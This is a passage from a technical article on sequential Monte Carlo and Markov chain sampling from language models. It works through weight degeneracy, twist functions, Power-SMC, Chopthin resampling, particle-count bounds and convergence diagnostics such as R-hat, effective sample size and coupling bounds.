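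The logarithm of Ẑ is biased downwards. The logarithm is concave, so an underestimate lowers the average by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. With two particles in the toy model, Ẑ is 1 with probability 0.16, 0.55 with probability 0.48 and 0.1 with probability 0.36. These values average 0.46, but their logarithms average −1.12, which is below log 0.46 = −0.78. Lew and colleagues point out that this shortfall is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the sampler's output to the target, which makes log Ẑ useful for measuring the distance between them.

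The spread of Ẑ also bounds the sampling error. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the total variation distance between the target and the distribution of a text drawn from the final population is at most half the average relative error of Ẑ, or E|Ẑ − Z|/(2Z). For two particles in the toy model, the bound is 0.28. The actual distance is 0.27, because the sampler returns B with probability 0.60 instead of 0.87.

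We can use the same identity to combine runs. Pooling two-particle runs with equal weight would still give B a share of 0.60, however many runs there were. Weighting each run by its Ẑ makes B's share converge to the correct 0.87 as the number of runs grows.

### Effective sample size and lost variety

The usual measure of how uneven the weights are is the particle effective sample size, 1/ΣW², where the W are the weights rescaled to add up to 1. It equals N, the number of particles, when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. For four particles with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, so the effective sample size is about 1.9 out of 4.

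Resampling resets the effective sample size to 4. In systematic resampling, the usual scheme, each particle's number of copies is N times its weight, rounded either up or down. The heavy particle, with an expected 2.8 copies, gets two or three, and each light one survives with probability 0.4. Four times in five, the new population consists of three copies of the heavy text and one other text, so it contains only two different texts even though its effective sample size is the maximum.

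The copies diverge as they grow, but no later step can change the tokens they shared when the sampler copied them. (A Metropolis–Hastings chain can cut a text within that part and regenerate the rest.) An SMC run can therefore end with 64 different texts that all share their first 300 tokens. For anything those tokens determine, such as the method of proof, the run has produced only one draw.

*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) records two counts that reveal this kind of loss: the number of founding particles that still have descendants, and the number of different complete texts at the end. Both are needed because separate lineages can arrive at the same text and one lineage can branch into many. It also helps to give each particle a new label at several positions, say every 100 tokens, and carry the labels through each resampling. The number of labels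 from token 300 that survive to the end is an upper bound on the number of distinct 300-token openings in the final texts, and equals it if no two particles had the same opening when they were labelled.

A third check compares log Ẑ across independent runs. If the values vary by several units, the population is too small. If they are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound from Golowich and colleagues limits the total variation distance to about 0.04.

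All these checks can fail together if no particle enters a mode. Suppose that the target has two modes with half the mass each, that the proposal enters one of them with probability 0.001, and that a particle's weight depends only on its mode. With 64 particles, 94 per cent of runs never enter the rare mode. In those runs all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 64, the sampler never resamples, every lineage survives, and Ẑ is half of Z. Ten independent runs would all give this wrong value with probability 0.53.

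When one particle enters the rare mode, its weight is about 1,000 times that of the others. The effective sample size falls to 1.1 and Ẑ jumps to 8.3 times Z. The run that found the missing half of the target therefore looks like the worst of the set. Discarding it as an outlier would remove the only evidence of the problem. The unbiasedness of Ẑ does not help, because it concerns an average that includes these rare, very large values.

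### Twist functions

In the toy model, the weights say nothing about the constraint until the second token. A longer text might use up thousands of tokens before a reward or a grammar check separates good particles from bad ones. A twist function ψ_t supplies an earlier signal. It estimates, from a partial text, how well the completions will score, and it changes the intermediate target to s_t = p(x₁…x_t) · ψ_t(x₁…x_t). The incremental weight becomes

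w_t = [p(x_t | x₁…x_{t−1}) / q(x_t | x₁…x_{t−1})] · [ψ_t(x₁…x_t) / ψ_{t−1}(x₁…x_{t−1})].

The target multiplies the base model's probability by a factor φ, such as exp(r(x)/β) for a reward r. At the last step, φ replaces ψ. The earlier twists then cancel in the product of the weights, so the estimate of Z stays unbiased even with a poor twist function, which only increases the number of particles needed for an accurate estimate.

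The ideal twist is the average of φ over the base model's completions. Zhao and colleagues show that it makes every intermediate target equal to the distribution of openings under the real target. For the constraint in the toy model, the ideal twist is 0.1 after A and 1 after B. The best proposal for a single step is proportional to p · ψ_t, which here gives A a probability of 0.06/0.46 = 0.13 and B a probability of 0.87. Every particle then gets weight 0.46 at the first token and 1 afterwards. Because the weights are equal across particles at each step, Ẑ always equals Z and one particle is enough.

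For real texts, the ideal twist is a sum over every continuation, so it is as hard to compute as Z. Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate the twist by contrasting partial texts from the target with partial texts from the current approximation. Other systems instead use a process reward model, which is trained to score unfinished solutions, or a program written for the task.

### Constraints on code, queries and molecules

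*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) divides constraints by how much computation they take to check. A grammar can quickly rule out tokens across the whole vocabulary, so it goes into the proposal as a mask. Slower checks go into the weights. For Python code, the slow check runs the unfinished program on a test case and sets the weight to zero if it crashes. For database queries, it tests whether each column belongs to a table in the query. The Python particles grow by a line at each step instead of a token, so that the sampler compares them at similar points.

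The table shows average scores with ten particles. The score is accuracy except for molecules, where it is a standard index of drug-likeness. Importance sampling here means SMC without resampling, which completes all the texts before weighting them.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Python | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Masking | 0.09 | 0.19 | – | 0.56 |
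| Importance sampling | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| SMC | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

Resampling helped in three of the four tasks because it addresses a known weakness of importance sampling. The number of samples importance sampling needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence from the target to the proposal, according to a 2018 theorem by Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis that Loula and colleagues cite. At a divergence of 10, it needs roughly e¹⁰, or 22,000, samples.

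On the planning task, SMC's accuracy was 0.32 with 5 particles, 0.42 with 10 and 0.61 with 50, so ten particles were too few to bring the output close to its limit. On the molecule and database query tasks, the scores barely changed between 5 and 50 particles. This could mean that 5 particles were enough, or that populations of all three sizes missed the same texts.

Loula and colleagues also compared the methods' distances from the target, using one representative problem per task and 100 runs of each method. They estimated log Z minus the KL divergence from each method's output to the target. Log Z is the same for every method on a given problem, so these figures rank the methods but don't show how far each one is from the target. Correcting the masked proposals with weights brought the output closer in all four tasks. Resampling brought it closer still for planning and Python and made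 no significant difference for the other two.

The original method of Lew and colleagues resamples by extending several copies of each unfinished particle and then selecting N of them without replacement, which avoids duplicates. On database queries, Loula and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.61 for this scheme and 0.62 for their own, with overlapping error ranges.

### Power-SMC

Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (February 2026) applied SMC to the power distribution in *Power-SMC*. The score of a partial text is its base-model probability raised to the power α, so the incremental weight is p(x_t | x₁…x_{t−1})^α / q(x_t | x₁…x_{t−1}). They prove that, among proposals that depend only on the text so far, the base model at temperature 1/α is the only one for which this weight does not depend on the token drawn. The weight is then the constant that normalizes the tempered token probabilities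 at that position.

The weights still become uneven, because the constant is smaller when the model is less certain of the next token, and the differences between texts multiply over hundreds of tokens. In the toy model with α = 2, every particle has weight 0.52 after the first token, and about 69 per cent of the particles begin with A. At the second token, the constant is 0.1 after A and 1 after B, so the effective sample size of a large population drops to 45 per cent of N.

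Power-SMC addresses this in two ways. It raises the exponent gradually from 1 to α over the first 100 tokens, multiplying the weights by a correction at each increase so that the final target stays the same. This lets the particles spread out over different openings before the weights diverge. Power-SMC also checks the effective sample size every 64 tokens and resamples when it is below half of N.

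The experiments used 64 particles and α = 4. On competition mathematics problems, Power-SMC took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary generation, depending on the model. Karan and Du's Metropolis–Hastings sampler took 16 to 28 times as long, mainly because its steps must run one after another. Power-SMC has no twist function, so its intermediate targets, like the stages of Karan and Du's sampler, don't account for how an opening's probability is spread over its completions. Resampling can therefore drop an opening that would have had a high weight later.

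Azizi and colleagues report that about 14 of 64 distinct ancestors typically remained after a resampling. They present this as a memory saving, since the program needs to store only 14 sets of intermediate results, but it also measures lost variety. Texts of up to 2,048 tokens allow as many as 32 checks, each of which may trigger another resampling. An October 2026 study found that Power-SMC populations do collapse.

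### Chopthin

Ahmadi and colleagues, who include four of the inventors of Power-SMC, replaced its resampling step in September 2026. They use Chopthin, a method that Axel Gandy and Din-Houn Lau published in 2016. Instead of making all the weights equal, it limits the ratio of the largest to the smallest to a chosen value η. It computes a threshold a from the current weights and treats particles in three ways:

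- A particle with weight W below a survives with probability W/a, and its weight rises to a.
- A particle with weight between a and ηa/2 passes through unchanged.
- A heavier particle splits into copies that share its weight.

Ahmadi and colleagues set η to 5.83, which gives a threshold of 0.135 for the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Each particle of weight 0.1 survives with probability 0.74, compared with 0.4 under systematic resampling, and the expected number of different texts rises from 2.2 to 3.2. The sampler carries the weights, which are still uneven, into the next step. The expected total weight of each particle's descendants equals the particle's own weight, so the target is unchanged.

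With 32 particles, the limit on the ratio also guarantees an effective sample size of at least 13.2 after resampling, whereas systematic resampling would restore it to 32. Chopthin thus keeps more variety but has a lower effective sample size, so ranking the two methods by effective sample size would wrongly favour systematic resampling.

Chopthin modestly increased measured variety. With 32 particles and α = 2, it left an average of 15.2 distinct complete texts on the mathematics problems, compared with 13.0 under systematic resampling. Its final population also contained a correct answer more often in 13 of 15 combinations of model and task. The full method then returns the answer that the most distinct texts support. This improved accuracy, but as Ahmadi and colleagues note, the result is not a sample from the power distribution. Chopthin also cannot find a mode that no particle has entered,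 since it only decides which existing particles to keep.

### How many particles are enough

Golowich and colleagues prove a bound for SMC that proposes tokens from the base model and uses a twist function, which they call a value estimate. Two quantities determine it. The first, C, is the largest factor by which the target makes any next token more likely than the base model does. In the toy constraint problem C is 10, because the one valid token after A has probability 0.1 under the base model and 1 under the target. The other is the χ² divergence at each step t, written χ²_t, which measures how far the intermediate target built from the value estimate is from the ideal one. It is the average ratio of the ideal probability to the estimated one, taken over texts from the ideal distribution, minus 1. For texts of H steps and a population of N particles, the total variation distance from the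 target is at most

√(C/N) · (H + Σ √χ²_t),

where the sum runs over all steps but the last. Earlier theory required the value estimate to be accurate for every partial text, whereas this bound needs accuracy only on average.

With C = 2, 100 steps and perfect value estimates, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes two million particles. The guarantee covers only one text from each run, since texts from the same run share ancestors and so are not independent.

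The accuracy of SMC depends somewhat on text length, even with perfect value estimates. Golowich and colleagues show this with texts made of fair coin flips, where each 1 doubles the score. The target gives 1 a probability of 2/3 at every position. SMC gives it slightly less, because a particle that draws a 1 competes for copies with other particles that also drew a 1. With N particles, the shortfall is at least 0.148/N per token. With 32 particles, a text of 1,000 tokens is missing about 5 1s on average, which is a third of a standard deviation. To keep this error small, N must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the length.

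To fix this, Golowich and colleagues propose a variant that accepts or rejects each extended particle independently of the others. It extends a randomly chosen particle, accepts the new token with probability proportional to the ratio of the new value estimate to the old one, and repeats until it has N particles. The bound no longer contains H or C, but the running time depends on C's counterpart for the estimated values. With perfect value estimates, a single particle gives exact samples.

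In practice, value estimates contain small errors that accumulate over a text. The ideal twist of a partial text equals the average of the ideal twists one token later, and the Bellman error measures how far an estimate departs from this rule. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove that the computation SMC needs grows only polynomially with the number of steps T if the Bellman error is at most of order 1/T and the estimate never changes by more than a fixed factor in one step. They also prove that in the worst case larger errors make the computation exponential for any method. The threshold depends on T because errors compound. An error of 1 per cent per step grows to a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps and about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.

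Golowich and colleagues prove another limit, for any method that chooses its particles at each step without using value estimates from later steps. Even if every estimate is within a factor of about 20 of the true value, the number of particles must grow with the text's length H, at least as fast as log H/(4 log log H). No fixed number of particles is therefore enough for all lengths, but the bound matters little in practice because it is only about 1 for a text of 10,000 tokens. Where the number needed falls between that figure and the millions given by the upper bound is still unknown.

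The experiments testing the theory used a target that could also be sampled exactly. The base model was a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with one prompt, and the target was the same model with another prompt. One experiment varied how much the two prompts differed. In another, both prompts asked for the same short story, but the value estimates were biased towards a different style, such as a news article, and this bias shrank to zero by the last token. Each experiment had about 50 cases and used 32 particles. As the theory predicts, the sampling error rose with the difference between the prompts in the first experiment and with the error of the value estimates in the second. In a further test, the sampling error fell as the number of particles increased from 2 to 128.

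These results support the theory's choice of quantities more than its formula. Golowich and colleagues replaced both quantities with KL divergences, because C was too large to compute and the χ² estimates were too noisy. They note that the χ² values were far larger than the number of particles, so the bound guaranteed nothing even where SMC worked well. Their error measure compared only the average log-probabilities of the texts under the two prompts, and these averages can be equal for two quite different distributions.

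Golowich and colleagues made the value estimates of a process reward model sharper or flatter on ten competition mathematics problems, and the settings with a larger χ² divergence often gave more correct answers rather than fewer. They suspect that sharp estimates remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but lose some modes of the target distribution. Losing modes is a serious fault in a sampler, but it does no harm to someone who needs only one correct answer.

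## Running several chains and comparing them

A chain stuck in one of two modes can appear to have converged, but a second chain started in the other mode soon reveals the problem because the two produce visibly different texts. Comparing chains from different starts is therefore the standard check on a Markov chain sampler, and it requires only the chains' output. Diagnostics can detect a failure to converge but in general cannot prove convergence, according to *MCMC diagnostics and sampling multimodal distributions*, a chapter of course notes from the University of Helsinki.

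### Starting texts and burn-in

The starting texts should differ from one another more than typical draws from the target do. For a sampler of mathematical solutions, one chain could start from a proof by induction, another from a proof by contradiction, a third from a long calculation and a fourth from a wrong answer. Prompting a model for each kind is an easy way to get them. Independent draws from the base model are less useful because they can all miss the same mode. If a draw lands in a particular mode one time in twenty, four draws all miss it with probability 0.81.

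Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues recommend running at least four chains (*Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, 2019). A common choice is to discard the first half of each chain as burn-in. In Karan and Du's staged sampler, only the ten steps of the last stage count, so checking convergence requires lengthening that stage.

### Choosing text statistics

Most diagnostics compare numbers, so each text must be reduced to a few statistics. It is best to choose these before looking at the output, because afterwards it is easy to find some that happen to agree across chains.

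| Text statistic | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the target | Chains stuck among less likely texts | Different modes with similar log-probability |
| Length | Mistakes in the treatment of length, runaway repetition | Any difference in content |
| Constraint features, such as the number of joins in a database query | Different ways of meeting the constraint | Everything the constraint does not mention |
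| Topic, as scored by a classifier | Slow movement between subjects | Differences within a subject, classifier errors |
| Final answer | Disagreement on the result a user will report | Different methods that lead to the same answer |
| Distance to a fixed reference text | Movement towards or away from that text | Different texts at the same distance |

Whether a text satisfies a hard constraint is a poor statistic for comparing chains, because every text in every chain satisfies it. A statistic that never changes within any chain also breaks the usual formulas, which divide by its within-chain variance. If the statistic has a different constant value in each chain, some programs return an easily overlooked error code instead of a large number that would warn the user.

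### Trace plots and R-hat

A trace plot shows a statistic against the step number, with one line per chain. Lines at different levels mean the chains are exploring different regions. A shared upward or downward trend means the burn-in was too short, and a long flat stretch means the text has stopped changing. With thousands of steps, the lines become hard to tell apart. Vehtari and colleagues prefer rank plots, which rank the values from all the chains together and show a histogram of each chain's ranks. If the chains agree, every histogram is roughly flat.

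R-hat puts the comparison into one number. Suppose that M chains of N steps each supply values of one text statistic. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and D the variance of the M chain means (many textbooks write B for N·D). If all the chains sample the same distribution, W estimates its variance, and D is small because long averages vary little. If the chains are in different regions, W covers only the spread inside a region, while D picks up the gaps between them. An estimate of the total variance is

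V = (N − 1)/N · W + D,

and R-hat is √(V/W). The factor (N − 1)/N makes V correct on average for independent draws, for which D averages W/N.

Two long chains with mean log-probabilities of −100 and −110, each with a variance of 4, would both look settled if examined separately. The means lie 5 either side of −105, so their variance is D = (5² + 5²)/(2 − 1) = 50, V is about 54, and R-hat is √(54/4), or about 3.7.

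R-hat does not show which chain is in the region that holds more of the target's probability. If one chain is in a region of texts with log-probabilities near −100 and another is in a region near −110, a text in the first region is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as one in the second. The second region still holds more of the target's probability if it contains more than about 22,000 times as many texts. Discarding the chain with the lower log-probability could therefore remove most of the target distribution.

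Even chains that have converged give an R-hat slightly above 1, because their averages differ by chance. If each chain is equivalent to n independent draws, D averages about W/n and R-hat is about √(1 + 1/n). R-hat is then about 1.1 for five draws and 1.01 for fifty. The Helsinki notes give 1.1 as the commonly used threshold. Vehtari and colleagues advise using a sample only if R-hat is below 1.01, because they have seen R-hat fall below 1.1 well before convergence.

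### Splitting, ranking and folding

The basic formula has blind spots, and Vehtari and colleagues remove three of them.

Two chains that both drift from −120 to −100 have the same mean, so their R-hat is about 1. Splitting each chain in half and treating the halves as separate chains gives means of −115 and −105. With a variance of 4 around the trend, R-hat rises to 1.9. For the chains at −100 and −110, splitting lowers R-hat from 3.7 to 3.1, because the sum of squares in D is divided by 3 instead of 1. R-hat values are therefore comparable only between runs with the same number of chains.

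A few extreme values can hide a large difference between chains. If one of the 1,000 texts in the chain at −100 is degenerate, with a log-probability of −3,000, it inflates W so much that the unsplit R-hat falls from 3.7 to 1.00. Rank normalisation prevents this by ranking the values from all the chains together and replacing each value with the standard normal quantile for its rank. R-hat is then about 2.1 with or without the degenerate text. This is the highest value that rank-normalised R-hat can reach for two unsplit chains of equal length, so a value of 2 is extreme.

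Chains can also have the same average but different spreads. If one chain's texts are always about 190 or 210 tokens long and another's about 100 or 300, both average 200. Folding replaces each value with its distance from the overall median. Here that distance is about 10 in the first chain and 100 in the second. Vehtari and colleagues compute R-hat on both the original and the folded values, after rank normalisation, and report the larger.

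### Chain effective sample size

Successive texts in a chain resemble each other, so an average over N steps is less precise than an average over N independent draws. Let σ² be the variance of a text statistic, and ρ_t its autocorrelation at lag t, the correlation between values t steps apart. The variance of the average is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of steps, divided by N². For a long chain this is close to

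σ²/N · (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …).

The average of n independent draws has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the chain effective sample size:

n = N/(1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …).

If the autocorrelation is 0.9 at lag 1 and shrinks by the same factor at each further lag, the ρ_t sum to 9, the denominator is 19, and 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 526 independent draws. For the chain that switches between two equal modes with probability 0.001 per step, the indicator of being in a given mode has autocorrelation 0.998^t at lag t. The sum is 499 and the denominator is 999, so 10,000 steps are equivalent to only about ten independent draws. Getting the equivalent of 400 would take about 400,000 steps.

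The true autocorrelations are unknown and estimates at long lags are mostly noise, so standard programs add the estimates in consecutive pairs and stop when a pair's sum turns negative. A chain that never leaves its first mode is a more serious problem, because its draws don't show the slow correlation and the formula can give an effective sample size in the thousands. Vehtari and colleagues therefore include the difference between chains in the autocorrelation estimates. For the chains at −100 and −110, the combined estimate is at least 1 − 1/3.7², or 0.93, at every lag, even if the draws within each chain are independent. When chains are stuck in different modes, the resulting effective sample size is close to the number of distinct modes they have found.

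Vehtari and colleagues recommend a total effective sample size of at least 400 before relying on R-hat, which is 50 for each half of four chains. With 400 effective draws, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points for a share near one half. For a mode with 1 per cent of the probability, it is 0.5 percentage points, so the estimate is barely usable. Effective sample size varies between statistics computed from the same chains, so each reported quantity needs its own. Vehtari and colleagues also suggest plotting effective sample size against the number of steps. It should grow in proportion to the number of steps, and if it stalls or falls, running the same sampler for longer probably won't solve the problem.

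Many text samplers keep only the last text of each short chain, which leaves too little history for either diagnostic. An alternative is to run many chains from each kind of start and compare the final texts. In the two-mode example, suppose 100 chains start in each mode and run for 100 steps. On average, 91 per cent of the chains that started in the first mode will end there, compared with 9 per cent of those that started in the second. The gap of 82 percentage points shows that the chains still depend heavily on where they started.

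### Diagnostics for objects that are not numbers

Biologists face a similar problem with phylogenetic trees, diagrams of how species descend from common ancestors. They sample trees by MCMC, and a tree, like a text, has no natural average or variance. Klawitter, Berling and colleagues (2026), in *On estimating the effective sample size of phylogenetic trees in an autocorrelated chain*, tested seven ways of estimating a chain's effective sample size on artificial chains for which they knew the number of independent trees, or at least a lower bound on it. They recommend two:

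- For each clade (a group made up of an ancestor's descendants), record whether each tree contains it, compute the effective sample size of that series of zeros and ones, and average over clades.
- Pick up to 100 trees from the chain at random as references, record every tree's distance to each, compute the effective sample size of each series, and take the median.

A more elaborate method that compares every pair of trees was at least 750 times slower and no more accurate overall.

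They also found that poor mixing can be spotted by cutting a chain into pieces and adding up the pieces' effective sample sizes. If the chain mixes well, the total should stay about the same. It did for a set of mouse lemur trees with two modes that the chain moved between easily. For a set of parasitic fungi, whose chain stayed in each mode for long periods, the total rose with the number of pieces. It would also rise for the two-mode text chain. Nine in ten of that chain's 100-step pieces contain no crossing and look well mixed, so the pieces' effective sample sizes could add up to thousands instead of ten.

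Both recommended methods carry over to text, with adjustments. Trees on the same species share many clades, but two long texts may share hardly any long phrases, and a phrase that occurs in only one text is useless as a feature. Better features are choices that many texts make in different ways, such as the method of proof or the library a program imports. The lowest effective sample size is more informative for text than the average, because a hundred freely changing words can keep the average high even when one choice never changes.

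Duttweiler, Klus and colleagues (2024), in *The Traceplot Thickens*, propose choosing a distance between states, using it to map each state to a number, and applying the ordinary diagnostics to those numbers. One map is the distance to a reference. Another starts at a random state, moves repeatedly to the nearest unvisited state, and assigns each state the total distance travelled to reach it. This second map uses more information but may need the distance between every pair of states, which is about 8 million distances for 4,000 different texts. They tested the method on networks with 210 possible arrows. The trace of a single arrow was nearly constant and uninformative, whereas the mapped trace showed long flat stretches and one of the five chains in a separate region.

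They stress that the distance should match how the sampler moves. Counting the tokens that differ suits a sampler that replaces one word at a time, but it can be badly misleading for one that rewrites endings. Two 300-token texts that differ only in their first token are one apart by this count, yet to move between them the sampler must cut at the first token and reproduce the other 299 exactly. Counting all the tokens from the first difference to the end gives a distance of 300, which reflects the difficulty much better. Distances between vectors that represent meaning are unaffected by harmless rewording, but they also miss any distinction that the vectors fail to capture.

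### Coupled chains and meeting times

R-hat and effective sample size do not measure how far a chain is from its stationary distribution. Coupling, which Sana and colleagues used on RoBERTa, can. Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, turn the time until two coupled chains meet into an upper bound:

1. Run chain X alone for L steps, called the lag.
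2. Start chain Y, choosing its starting text by the same random procedure as for X.
3. Advance both chains with shared random numbers until their texts are identical, and record X's step count, τ. From then on they stay identical.

The total variation distance from the stationary distribution after t steps is at most the average, over many such pairs, of

max(0, ⌈(τ − L − t)/L⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With a lag of 100, a pair that needs 260 joint steps to meet contributes 2 to the bound at t = 100, 1 at t = 200 and nothing from t = 260 onwards.

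This works because X has taken t + L steps when Y has taken t, and the distance between the distributions at those two times cannot exceed the probability that the two texts differ. Repeated jumps from t to t + L, then to t + 2L and so on, lead to the stationary distribution, so the distance from the distribution at step t to the stationary one is at most the sum of these probabilities. That sum is the average number of jumps before the chains meet, which is the quantity in the formula.

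The bound can be checked exactly in the toy model. Suppose the target is the power distribution with α = 2, and both chains receive the same fresh candidate from the base model and the same random number for the acceptance step. If one chain is at B's text and the other is at an A text, they meet when the candidate is B (probability 0.4) or an A text that both accept (0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09), so they stay apart with probability 0.51. Chains at two different A texts always meet at the next step. If both chains start from an A text and the lag is long, X is at B with probability 0.82 when Y starts, and the bound is 0.82 × 0.51^t, which equals the true distance.

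Bounds for real samplers are usually looser, and may be much looser for long texts. Some samplers pick a random cut point and rewrite the text from there. Two chains can share the cut point and the random numbers, but they get the same candidate only when the cut falls at or before the first token where their texts differ. If two 500-token texts differ from the first token and cuts are uniform, this happens once in 500 steps on average, and both chains must then accept the candidate to meet.

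Coupling can also miss a mode. Biswas and colleagues sampled a target with two well-separated modes, starting every chain on the same side. With a lag of 1, the first 1,000 pairs all met quickly in the nearer mode, so convergence looked fast. Among 5,000 pairs, a few had a chain that jumped to the other mode before meeting, and the bound became much larger. With a lag of 18,000, the bound barely changed with the number of pairs. A long lag helps because it gives X time to leave the nearer mode. In the two-mode text example, X has a 49 per cent chance of being in the other mode after 2,000 steps, so even a handful of pairs would probably reveal that mode. However, each pair needs L extra steps, and *Double Happiness* (2020) notes that the bound falls much more slowly with the lag than with t.

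The method extends to sequential Monte Carlo. A Metropolis–Hastings chain can treat a complete run as one proposal and accept it with probability min(1, Ẑ′/Ẑ), where Ẑ′ and Ẑ are the new and current estimates of the normalising constant. With a long lag, the bound for a text drawn from a single run is this chain's long-run rejection rate. For the two-particle run in the toy constraint problem, this bound is 0.36, looser than the 0.28 from Golowich and colleagues' bound.

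### Agreement between chains that are all wrong

Suppose four chains start in the same mode of the two-mode example and run for 100 steps each. The probability that no chain crosses to the other mode is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.67. So about two times in three, every statistic agrees across the chains even though they have missed half of the target. With 1,000 steps each, the probability that no chain crosses falls to 0.02. R-hat is then likely to rise, although the chains have explored more of the target, because they have spent different amounts of time in each mode.

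Starting chains in both modes does not reveal poor mixing if the chosen statistic has the same distribution in each. If proofs by induction and by contradiction have similar log-probabilities, for example, the R-hat of the log-probability will be near 1 even when two chains sample only induction proofs and two sample only contradiction proofs. Duttweiler and colleagues criticise the common habit of plotting only the log-probability for this reason.

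Biswas and colleagues use a model of magnetism in which each site on a 32 × 32 grid is +1 or −1 and neighbours tend to agree. The usual statistic counts agreements between neighbours, so it stays the same if every sign flips. A chain stuck among mostly positive grids therefore gives a trace that matches one from a chain stuck among mostly negative grids. For a sampler that changed one site at a time, the coupling bound levelled off, which was a warning sign that a trace of this statistic could not show.

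Chains can have the same average for a statistic even when its values differ between them. Duttweiler and colleagues built a target with three equal modes at −3, 0 and 3, and a sampler that often proposes to change the sign of the current value. Six of their seven chains moved between −3 and 3, and one stayed near 0. Every chain had a mean of about 0, so R-hat was 1.01 and the effective sample size was 6,237 out of 14,000 draws. But the middle mode received a seventh of the draws instead of a third. R-hat rose to 2.84 when it was computed with a distance based on the sampler's proposal and acceptance probabilities. Folding would also have caught the error, because the distance from the median is about 3 in six chains and about 0 in the other.

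### A curve that has to fall

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, use chains of rewritten texts to study how language models classify. In one task, a model rewrites a patient's description to change one concept, such as sensitivity to light, and keeps the result if that concept changed as intended and at most one or two others changed. Each original text starts one chain of 11 rounds, and in each round the model attempts one rewrite per concept. To check convergence, they pool all the texts so far, compute the share of each combination of concept values, and measure the KL divergence between these shares and those in the previous pool.

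This curve falls whether or not the chains settle, because round k supplies only 1/k of the pool if every round adds the same number of texts. If a concept always appears in 90 per cent of the texts in odd rounds and 10 per cent in even rounds, its pooled share goes 0.9, 0.5, 0.63, 0.5 and so on, approaching one half. The KL divergence is 0.51 at round 2, 0.036 at round 3 and 0.003 at round 11, although the process never settles.

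Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues recognise that the pooling forces the curve down, and they compare it with two reference curves. The upper one assumes that every new text has an unseen combination, and the lower one that the new texts match the existing pool. They treat a move from the upper curve to the lower one as convergence. But if the new texts matched the pool, the divergence would be zero. Their lower formula instead assumes that every text in the pool has its own combination and that each new text copies one of them. That cannot hold for their film reviews, where each review can contribute up to 55 rewrites and only 1,024 combinations are possible. At round 11 the lower curve is at about 0.02, so the process that alternates forever is already well below it.

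They add that the causal graphs learned from the pool stop changing for two of the three models and nearly stop for the third. But these graphs also come from the accumulated texts, so they would tend to stabilise even without convergence. A fairer test would compare separate rounds, such as the fifth and the eleventh, without pooling.

R-hat requires neither a known target distribution nor several chains from each starting point, the two reasons they gave for not using it. The formula uses only W, D and N, which come from the chains, and the usual design is one chain from each of several starts. They ran one chain per original text, so they had hundreds of different starts. Their chains are too short for R-hat, however. With five concepts, a chain holds at most 55 rewrites, so neither half can supply 50 independent draws. They could still compare the last round of the chains that began with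 migraine patients with the last round of those that began with influenza patients. Because the acceptance rule does not refer to any target distribution, agreement would show only that the chains no longer depended on where they started.

### Why no diagnostic works for every chain

*The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) proves that, under standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly, no fast diagnostic is reliable for every Markov chain. The result holds even when the task is easier than it is in practice. The diagnostic receives the complete program for one step of the chain and a correct, fairly small upper bound on the mixing time. It only has to distinguish a chain that is within total variation distance 1/4 − δ of stationarity after t steps from one that is still more than 1/4 + δ away after ct steps,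 where c is at least 1. It may give either answer for chains in between.

If the distance is measured from the worst start, this problem is coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as confirming that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. The connection shows in a chain whose states are the true/false assignments to a formula's 100 variables. The chain jumps to a random assignment if its current one does not satisfy the formula. If the current one does, the chain stays put with probability 0.999 and otherwise jumps to a random assignment. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the chain reaches its stationary distribution in one step. If exactly one does, a chain that starts at that assignment is more likely than not to still be there after 500 steps. Chains from random starts would almost never reach it among the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, so their traces and R-hat would look the same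 in both cases.

The problem is easier when the starting state is specified, but it is still hard for the class SZK. That class includes the problem of deciding whether two programs with random outputs produce nearly the same distribution or very different ones, and computer scientists know no fast method for this. Without the upper bound on the mixing time, the convergence problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the other two versions.

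These results concern the worst case over all chains. It can still be possible to prove that a particular sampler mixes fast, as the bound (1 − 1/M)ⁿ does for proposals that do not depend on the current text. But such a proof has to use specific properties of the sampler and its target, which R-hat and the other general-purpose diagnostics do not use.

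## Measuring the distance to the target distribution

R-hat and effective sample size compare a sampler's output with more output from the same sampler. Measuring the distance to the target distribution requires outside information, which is easiest to get in a test case with few enough possible texts to list.

### Test cases small enough to list

Full-size problems have far too many possible texts to score them all. The 40-token texts in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) allowed about 10¹⁸⁸ possibilities. A reduced test case keeps the real base model and sampler but permits, say, only ten tokens at each of three positions, which leaves 1,000 texts. The model can score them all in seconds, and dividing each score by the total gives the exact target distribution.

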